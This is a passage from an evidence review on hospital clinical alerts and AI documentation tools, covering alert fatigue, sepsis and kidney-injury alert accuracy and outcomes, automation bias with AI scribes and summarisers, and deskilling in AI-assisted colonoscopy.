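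Both explanations treat fatigue as a failure to respond, which may be too narrow. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described not noticing alerts or using mental shortcuts to skim them, while others described the effort of working out what an alert meant. A log of overrides doesn't show whether a doctor tried to understand an alert before dismissing it or never read it.

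### What an override means

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to a 2006 review cited by Ancker and colleagues. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) collected override rates for alerts that warn a patient may be allergic to a drug.

| Where | When | Allergy alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Veterans Affairs | 2001 | 72 of 105 (68.6%) |
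| US Department of Veterans Affairs | 2006 | 341 of 420 (81.2%) |
| A teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices | Over three years | 128,157 of 158,023 (81.1%) |
| Two academic medical centres | 2004 | 83.3% |
| Two academic medical centres | 2013 | 87.6% |
| A review of patient charts | Over five months | 153 of 175 (87.4%) |
| Two university hospitals | Not stated | 1,183 of 1,302 (90.9%) |

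Clinicians at the New York health centres overrode more than 99% of their drug alerts, a rate outside the range in the 2006 review. The Seoul rate was much lower, at 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts of many kinds, but the two studies counted overrides differently. The Seoul doctors did not have to respond to alerts, so Cha and colleagues counted an override whenever a doctor left the order unchanged.

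Many overrides are correct. Légat and colleagues list the reasons doctors commonly give: the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, the reaction only needs monitoring, or the benefit outweighs the risk. Sometimes the patient's record is wrong. One study in the review looked at patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance despite negative skin tests. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy put back in their records without good reason. A penicillin prescription for any of those 20 could trigger an alert that a doctor would probably be right to override.

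The review found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts. Harm was infrequent in that study, but Ancker and colleagues note that overrides have been associated with serious injuries and deaths. A high override rate usually reflects poor alerts rather than careless staff, but it doesn't show which dismissed alerts mattered.

### One right alert in eight

Ancker and colleagues mention that response rates may be low because of probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so has proved useful. If clinicians do this, how often they respond to an alert will depend heavily on its positive predictive value.

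The standard example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) gives its specificity as 83%.

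Out of 1,000 such admissions, 70 patients have sepsis and 930 do not. The model flags 33% of the 70, or about 23 patients, and misses 47. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 930, which is about 158 patients. So

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{23}{23 + 158} \approx 0.127$$

or roughly one right alert in eight.

Most of the alerts were wrong mainly because sepsis is uncommon. If the model had caught all 70 cases with the same specificity, it would still have raised 158 false alarms, and fewer than a third of its alerts would have been right. For half the alerts to be right at the original sensitivity, false alarms would have to fall to 23, which requires a specificity of about 97.5%. The same arithmetic applies to other uncommon events, including self-harm among students, which some schools use monitoring software to detect.

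If staff could not tell true alerts from false ones and responded only as often as alerts were correct, they would act on one alert in eight and therefore catch about three of the 23 real cases. In practice they can look at the patient, which should help, but then the alert may add nothing they don't already know. In the 2021 evaluation, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only 183, or about one in 38, were patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

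Epic's own analysis had been more favourable. One of the evaluators said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The evaluators thought that definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

### The newer version

These figures no longer apply to many hospitals. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Epic released a second version in November 2022, which uses a different kind of model that hospitals can train on data from their own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

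Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. Among other measures, they reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same hospitals. The table shows the new version's performance with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

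| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. The new version is clearly better, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had higher specificity than Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because its patients had sepsis less often.

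The last column is much worse than the one before it because it counts each score separately. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference at three hospitals near Boston, which ran an untuned copy of the new version on live data without showing staff its output. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction.

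Part of the gap comes from which score the usual method counts. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and discards earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays are usually shorter, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Nurses receive alerts as they come, so the count by prediction is probably closer to what staff experience, though the real number depends on how often a hospital lets the software repeat an alert.

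Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and they note that an alert can prompt those orders. This may turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one and make the model appear more accurate. The effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions. However, all four were already using alerts from the old version, which may have already raised the rate.

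### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Accuracy figures don't show whether patients benefit. A mediocre alert might still help if it reaches someone in time, and some of the evidence on sepsis alerts is encouraging.

One favourable result comes from a five-hospital study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an AI sepsis alert. Azamfirei and colleagues report that 6,877 patients in the study met the criteria for sepsis. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

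The study compared patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts were confirmed late or never, and patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, suggests that clinicians may confirm alerts faster for patients whose condition already looks treatable. A ward with enough staff to answer within three hours probably also provides good care in other ways. The study could not adjust for a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient or how stretched the ward was that night.

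Kshatri also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues, which pooled 22 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, covering 19,580 patients. The risk of death with alerts was 0.81 times the risk without them (interval 0.71 to 0.91), and patients received fluids and antibiotics sooner. But the studies differed in design and type of alert, and some hospitals changed other parts of sepsis care at the same time, as Pittsburgh did with its ordering system.

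Randomised trials handle this problem better. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised the use of a sepsis warning in an emergency department and found that patients got antibiotics sooner. Arabi and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge trial in Saudi Arabia, in which hospital wards switched on a simple rule-based sepsis alert one after another in random order, and found lower mortality after adjustment. Sepsis alerts can therefore probably speed up treatment, and some may well save lives, but that doesn't mean any particular product will. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure the new Epic version's effect on deaths. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight studies of other sepsis models and concluded that consistent benefit to patients still needed to be shown.

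### Kidney alerts that changed care but not outcomes

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a useful comparison because they involve little prediction. The software sends an alert when a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen by a set amount since earlier tests. Doctors define the condition by that rise, so false alarms should be less of a problem than with sepsis.

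Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, reported in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. For half of the 2,208 patients with kidney injury, an alert system messaged clinicians' mobile phones with the patient's bed number and test result, general treatment advice and the kidney specialists' phone number. It sent at most three messages per patient to limit alert fatigue.

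Clinicians did respond to the alerts. Within two days, 82.6% of patients in the alert group had received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% under usual care. Over three days, 5.0% of the alert group received anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys, compared with 11.0% under usual care. But kidney function over the following week was about the same in both groups. In the alert group, 19.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 17.7% under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

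*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies, six of them randomised. The risk of death with alerts was 0.96 times the risk without them (interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients in the alert groups were less likely to worsen by a full stage of kidney injury (0.91 times the risk), but more likely to have dialysis (1.16 times) and to see a kidney specialist (1.45 times).

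These results are a reason for caution about the sepsis evidence. Li and colleagues counted ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three randomised trials before theirs were less favourable. If sepsis research follows the same pattern, the pooled 19% reduction in deaths will prove to be an overestimate.

One of those trials, published in 2021 with 6,030 patients at several American hospitals, found higher death rates with alerts than with usual care at non-teaching hospitals. Chance is a serious possibility, because a trial that compares enough subgroups will usually find a difference in one of them. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect in any, there is a 64% probability that at least one result will fall below the usual 5% significance threshold. The pooled mortality figures, which include this trial, show no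 overall rise.

The alerts could plausibly also have done harm. They came without advice on treatment, so the response depended on whoever received them. Non-teaching hospitals may have fewer kidney specialists at hand, and a doctor who feels obliged to act could give fluids to a patient who already has too much fluid, or stop a drug the patient needs for another reason. None of this is established, and the Nanjing trial can't settle it because it took place in a teaching hospital.

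The increase in dialysis is harder to attribute to chance because it has appeared more than once. A 2015 trial found it among surgical ward patients, and in Nanjing the odds of dialysis in the surgical intensive care unit were 1.54 times as high with alerts as without. The extra dialysis could have been necessary or unnecessary. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of the pooled dialysis result as very low.

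### From an alert to an order

An alert can also do harm when staff respond as the hospital intends. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's system. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

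Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and he warned that it might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The woman may well have had sepsis, in which case any study of accuracy would count the alert as a success. The danger to her came from the response to the alert. The protocol attached one treatment to it, and the charge nurse passed that treatment on as an instruction, so an estimate of risk reached the bedside as an order and Hart's clinical objection looked like disobedience. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case beyond saying that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede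 it.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, described a milder version of this problem to Scientific American. He estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to assess every one. Such a rule prevents staff from ignoring alerts, but false ones still take up their time. Mitchell said nurses had to leave patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it rigorously tests its tools and that decisions remain with care teams.

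### Fewer and better alerts

Removing useless alerts sometimes lowers the override rate only modestly. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. Pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so they still dismissed most of the remaining alerts. Having fewer alerts also saves time, even if the override rate stays the same.

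Repeated alerts look like a better target. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in Ancker's study were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once had a 99.9% chance of overriding it again for the same patient, so suppressing these repeats would have hidden about one alert they would have accepted for every thousand suppressed. Some of those might matter, for instance if the patient's kidneys had deteriorated since the first alert, so a sensible rule would show the alert again when something relevant changes. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeats but did not test the effect.

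Grading alerts by severity could help staff find the serious ones. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Légat and colleagues report that doctors were more likely to accept an allergy alert when the prescribed drug matched the one in the record than when it only belonged to the same class. The Seoul hospital marked its alerts red, orange or blue, and the assistant in the Kenyan clinics used traffic-light colours.

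The Seoul alerts also interrupted doctors less. They appeared as a line of text under the prescription while the doctor was typing it, with no pop-up to close. The 61.9% override rate was low for the field, but the hospital had no comparison group, and the rate rose after a year.

A poor interface can add to the problem. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a survey of trainee doctors at Penn State's medical centre about a rule-based sepsis alert that popped up whenever they opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Most complained that it appeared for patients who plainly did not have sepsis or were already being treated for it. Doctors could silence it temporarily by selecting a reason why treatment was unnecessary, but the screen did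 not indicate this, and 36 of the 80 did not know they could suppress the alert. The most popular suggestion was an alert that did not interrupt, though the survey did not test any redesign. Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, so annoyed doctors may be over-represented.

Each hospital has to find its own alert threshold, which trades false alarms against missed cases. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new Epic version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would have fewer false alarms but miss more patients. Some models are designed to ease this tradeoff. COMPOSER, one of the models in Singla and colleagues' review, can return an "indeterminate" result when another model would have to give a doubtful score.

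Muting an alert for some hours after it first appears also reduces the burden on staff, but it may hide a useful warning. Wong and colleagues recommend muting, and estimated that doing so for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight hours, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, so the alert is muted when a warning would be useful. Muting might work better if it ended early when a patient's score rose sharply, though neither study tested this.

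Finally, an alert has to reach someone who can act on it. At Penn State, 27 of the 80 trainees said nurses also contacted them about alerts they had already seen, so one alert interrupted two people. In Tarabichi's trial, the warning went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, which makes sense when the aim is to give an antibiotic quickly. Kshatri recommends that hospitals specify a recipient, an expected response and an escalation route before they turn on an alert. The hospital in Hart's case seems to have had all three, so the expected response also needs to allow the bedside nurse to object.

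## Over-reliance on AI drafts and loss of clinical skill

Because AI drafts look finished, staff are more likely to trust them too much (automation bias) than to dismiss output they should have checked, as happens with alert fatigue. Doctors who rely on drafts for long enough may also lose some of the skill they need to check them.

### How a draft becomes a record

An ambient scribe records the consultation, converts the speech to text and passes the transcript to a language model, which writes a note in the usual clinical format. A chart summariser works from older notes, letters and test results. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a comparison in which the draft for a 15-minute visit was ready in about a minute. It also describes a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

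Errors can occur at every step. The software may mishear a drug name. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists how well the software handles different accents among the questions that still need research. The language model may leave out a symptom or record a relative's illness as the patient's own. It may also expand "MS" as multiple sclerosis when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

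A doctor may read and sign an AI draft at the end of a clinic, with a dozen more drafts waiting. The signed note becomes the doctor's statement, and a pharmacist or emergency doctor who opens it a month later usually can't tell which sentences the doctor wrote or checked. Other software may also repeat any errors in it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports an analysis of more than a million prompts to nine language models, which found that the models can pass on false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes. A wrong diagnosis in one signed note can therefore reappear in a later AI summary, where it looks like a second source.

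### Why review weakens as drafts improve

When an automated system rarely makes errors, the people reviewing its work become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, calls this automation complacency. Time pressure makes over-reliance more likely, and hospitals often buy these tools to relieve it. People also remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so a doctor may remember less of a visit when an AI scribe writes the note, and then has less to check the draft against.

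Suppose, using invented numbers, that 250 of every 1,000 AI drafts contain an important error and a wary doctor catches 90% of them, leaving 25 in the record. The supplier then improves the tool until only five drafts in 1,000 contain one. The doctor, who now sees an error only once every 200 notes, catches 30% of them, so three or four get through. Patients are much better off, even though the doctor now misses most of the errors. But if a software update later raises the number of drafts with errors to 50 in 1,000 and the doctor's habits stay the same, 35 errors get through, more than with the original tool.

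Clinicians reviewing AI drafts catch some kinds of error far more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to documents built from standard templates or drafted by a language model. Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had AI drafts, and clinicians edited 48 of those before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Doctors probably notice an invented symptom because they have just examined the child, but overlook a wrong expansion because it appears where they expect to see that term. None of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians was seriously consequential, but 117 cases are too few to rule out rare serious ones.

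A manager who counted only edits might have taken the 48 edited drafts as a sign of careful review. Light editing can mislead too, because it may mean that a draft is good or only that it reads well. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied summaries of hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the study covered 100 admissions, and trainee doctors changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries.

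*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. These users said they checked 70% of its output line by line, and 64% reported encountering an error that could have affected a patient. Users who trusted the output more checked less of it (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may reduce checking, but people who check more may also trust the tool less because they find more errors. The figures are self-reported, and staff may overstate how carefully they check.

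Review can still help. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review should work best when errors are as common as they were in those notes.

Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors, so a fair test compares them with AI drafts. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors assessed both kinds of narrative for 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. According to Stoiacovici and colleagues, overall quality was equivalent, but the AI narratives, which nobody had edited, had more errors, mostly omissions, and higher ratings for potential harm. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, by Song, Park and colleagues, tested edited AI drafts in South Korea, with six emergency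 physicians and 50 cases. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the edited drafts scored higher than manual notes on correctness (4.38 versus 4.20 out of five) and completeness (4.23 versus 4.03). The unedited drafts scored 4.34 on completeness, so the physicians' editing apparently removed some useful content.

### Drafted replies and planted errors

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they used. Time savings were inconsistent. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 Dutch clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft for 58% of the messages, but only about a quarter of all messages kept more than a tenth of the suggested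 text. One draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait up to three weeks before sending a stool sample, and the clinician changed this to four weeks.

Some mistakes in these drafts would be easy to overlook. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, the model recognised this only 76% of the time. A reply addressed to the wrong reader could reveal to a parent something the teenager had told the doctor in confidence, although the model disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases.

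Researchers can't tell from edit counts how many errors clinicians missed, but they can if they planted the errors themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments that did this. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI were divided into groups and worked through six written cases, with suggestions from a language model that they could consult. In half of the groups, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases, and the physicians who received these reasoned less accurately.

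Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than they would be in real screening, and no patient depended on the answers, so these figures do not estimate how often radiologists are misled at work.

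AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that no cancer was present.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' performance about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of the problem is how doctors take advice in general. They can also fail to take good advice. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Doctors need a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, because telling them to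 trust AI less would help in the mammography experiment but hurt in this one.

### What the scribes save

Doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients, according to Paul Lukac, who led a UCLA trial of AI scribes (UCLA Health, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*). The trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomised 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time spent in each note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall with DAX could be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, which may have diluted the effect. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* found the largest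 reductions among clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits.

A second randomised trial, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, gave AI scribes to 66 clinicians in three waves of 22. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribes saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and reduced exhaustion without lowering note quality. Professional fulfilment did not change significantly.

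Burnout results are mostly favourable. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study, reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. Doctors in that pilot reported saving hours a week, but the software logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence on time savings as low certainty, and its pooled estimate is compatible with no saving.

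In the UCLA trial, physicians' task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale with DAX and by 31.7 with Nabla, though the Nabla result narrowly missed significance. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. Another UCLA trial, registered as *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, hints at the size of this effect. It randomised 284 outpatient physicians to a chart summariser or usual care for 90 days. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries and saved 1.2 seconds of charting per encounter. Yet their task load fell by 27.4 points, nearly as much as with the scribes. Perhaps a summary makes a complicated patient less daunting even when it saves no time, but some of the reported relief may come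 just from being given help.

The relief is still worth having, but there is less evidence about safety. Physicians in the scribe trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale), and researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The ratings can reflect only errors the physicians noticed.

### The Mount Sinai evaluation

In August 2026 Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on a chart summariser built into Epic's record system at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters at seven hospitals. On average it drew on 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers built a second AI system to split each summary into single statements and look for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79%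 of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, an average of about seven per summary.

That count depends on the detector. Physicians agreed with it on 96.95% of the 295 statements in a validation set and disagreed on about nine. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held everywhere, the true figure would be nearer 9%. But the validation set contained only five summaries, so the margin could be wider in either direction. The rate also doesn't show how many of the flagged statements could have harmed a patient. The 5.8% is hard to judge too, since long hospital records are repetitive and a good summary may need only a few notes. But a doctor who reads only the summary can't know what the other notes contained.

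Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for anyone who relies on review. When the tool summarised the same chart twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors could therefore read different facts about the same patient, and checking one summary would not catch errors in another.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure seems high for a tool whose typical summary contains several flagged statements, though Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of scepticism.

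### Colonoscopy without the AI

Deskilling is harder to study than missed errors because researchers have to measure how doctors perform without the tool. Sánchez's review found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), at four Polish endoscopy centres. Colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel in which AI can mark possible growths on the video. Its usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

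The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed them. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After adjustment, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

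As with the Pittsburgh ordering system, this was a before-and-after comparison. Sánchez points out that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall, and that three months is too short to show whether it lasted.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Its percentages count examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

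| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Unaided after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4%, with AI still in use for other patients |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill in either group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have got used to waiting for its marker, a habit that could fade once they stop using AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on.

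The Norwegian result has other possible explanations. AI did not improve detection among the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial ignored polyps under 5 mm, where a lapse in attention might show first. It was also not precise enough to rule out a sizeable loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of detection after AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so their detection rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. Okumura and colleagues, cited in the Norwegian paper, also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, but the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years.

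Together, the studies fit a temporary lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill, but the evidence is too limited to be sure. Even a temporary lapse matters if some patients are examined without AI or the hospital has to withdraw it suddenly.

### Skills that trainees never acquire

Trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire skills that an experienced doctor who lost them may recover with practice. The closest test of this involved inexperienced doctors in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues expected these doctors to learn from the AI and stay better at finding polyps after it was removed. Detection rose while the AI was on, but after removal the adjusted odds of detection were practically the same as at the start (1.03 times, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The AI apparently helped the doctors find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own.

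It is less clear whether AI held the trainees back. About 17 months passed on average between the first and last phases, and trainees might have improved over that time anyway. Another study found that trainees' detection levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, which would make a flat result less worrying. Three of the seven trainees also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the start.

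AI-written clinical notes raise a similar concern. A junior doctor who writes up a patient has to decide which symptoms matter and what they indicate together. If an AI scribe writes the note, the trainee can skip that reasoning and still submit a better note than before. Schools have much the same concern about students who depend on AI tutors.

### When a lost skill matters

Some skills are safe to lose. Laboratory machines count blood cells, and few people worry that most doctors would be slow to do it by eye. The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, suggests that some radiology skills could also be safe to lose. Among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. If radiologists' unaided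 reading got somewhat worse in such a programme, women might still be better off, provided that the AI was always available and somebody would notice if its performance declined.

For colonoscopy the balance depends on how much the AI helps. In one randomised trial it raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If that gain and the Polish loss both held, a hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures:

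$$\frac{6.0}{14.4 + 6.0} \approx 0.29$$

Pedersen and colleagues cite two studies of everyday practice in which AI did not increase detection by experienced doctors, and they found the same in their own study. Without such an increase, there is no benefit to offset any loss of unaided skill.

### Safeguards

Planted errors still misled the 44 physicians after 20 hours of training, which is usually the first remedy suggested for over-reliance. The trial had no untrained group, though, so training may have reduced the effect.

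Another option is to have doctors form a judgement before they see the AI's. Sánchez includes this step in a framework for good reliance but gives no evidence that it works. It ought to help when the AI is wrong, since the doctor has an independent answer to compare. It could also make doctors stick to a wrong first answer, which is one of the untested explanations for why Goh's physicians gained so little from GPT-4. For drafts, doctors could write the diagnosis and plan in two lines before opening the scribe's note. This keeps most of the time saving and covers the part of the note where an error is likely to do most harm.

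Scheduled unaided practice could help doctors keep their skills, but the Polish study suggests it may not be enough. Its doctors were already doing many unaided procedures, about 34 each in the three months after AI arrived, and their detection still seems to have fallen. Practice may need feedback on what the doctor missed, or longer breaks from the AI. Sánchez recommends research on regular audits of unaided performance.

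Designers can also make checking easier by linking each statement in a draft to its source. This is more promising than having the AI explain its output, because a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping the doctor spot errors. At Stanford, a tool called MedAgentBrief linked each statement in a discharge summary to the note it came from. The medical reference service epocrates reports that time savings in the ten-week pilot were small and not statistically significant, though two-thirds of physicians felt the tool saved them time. Links should help a doctor catch an invented statement quickly, but they can't show what the draft left out.

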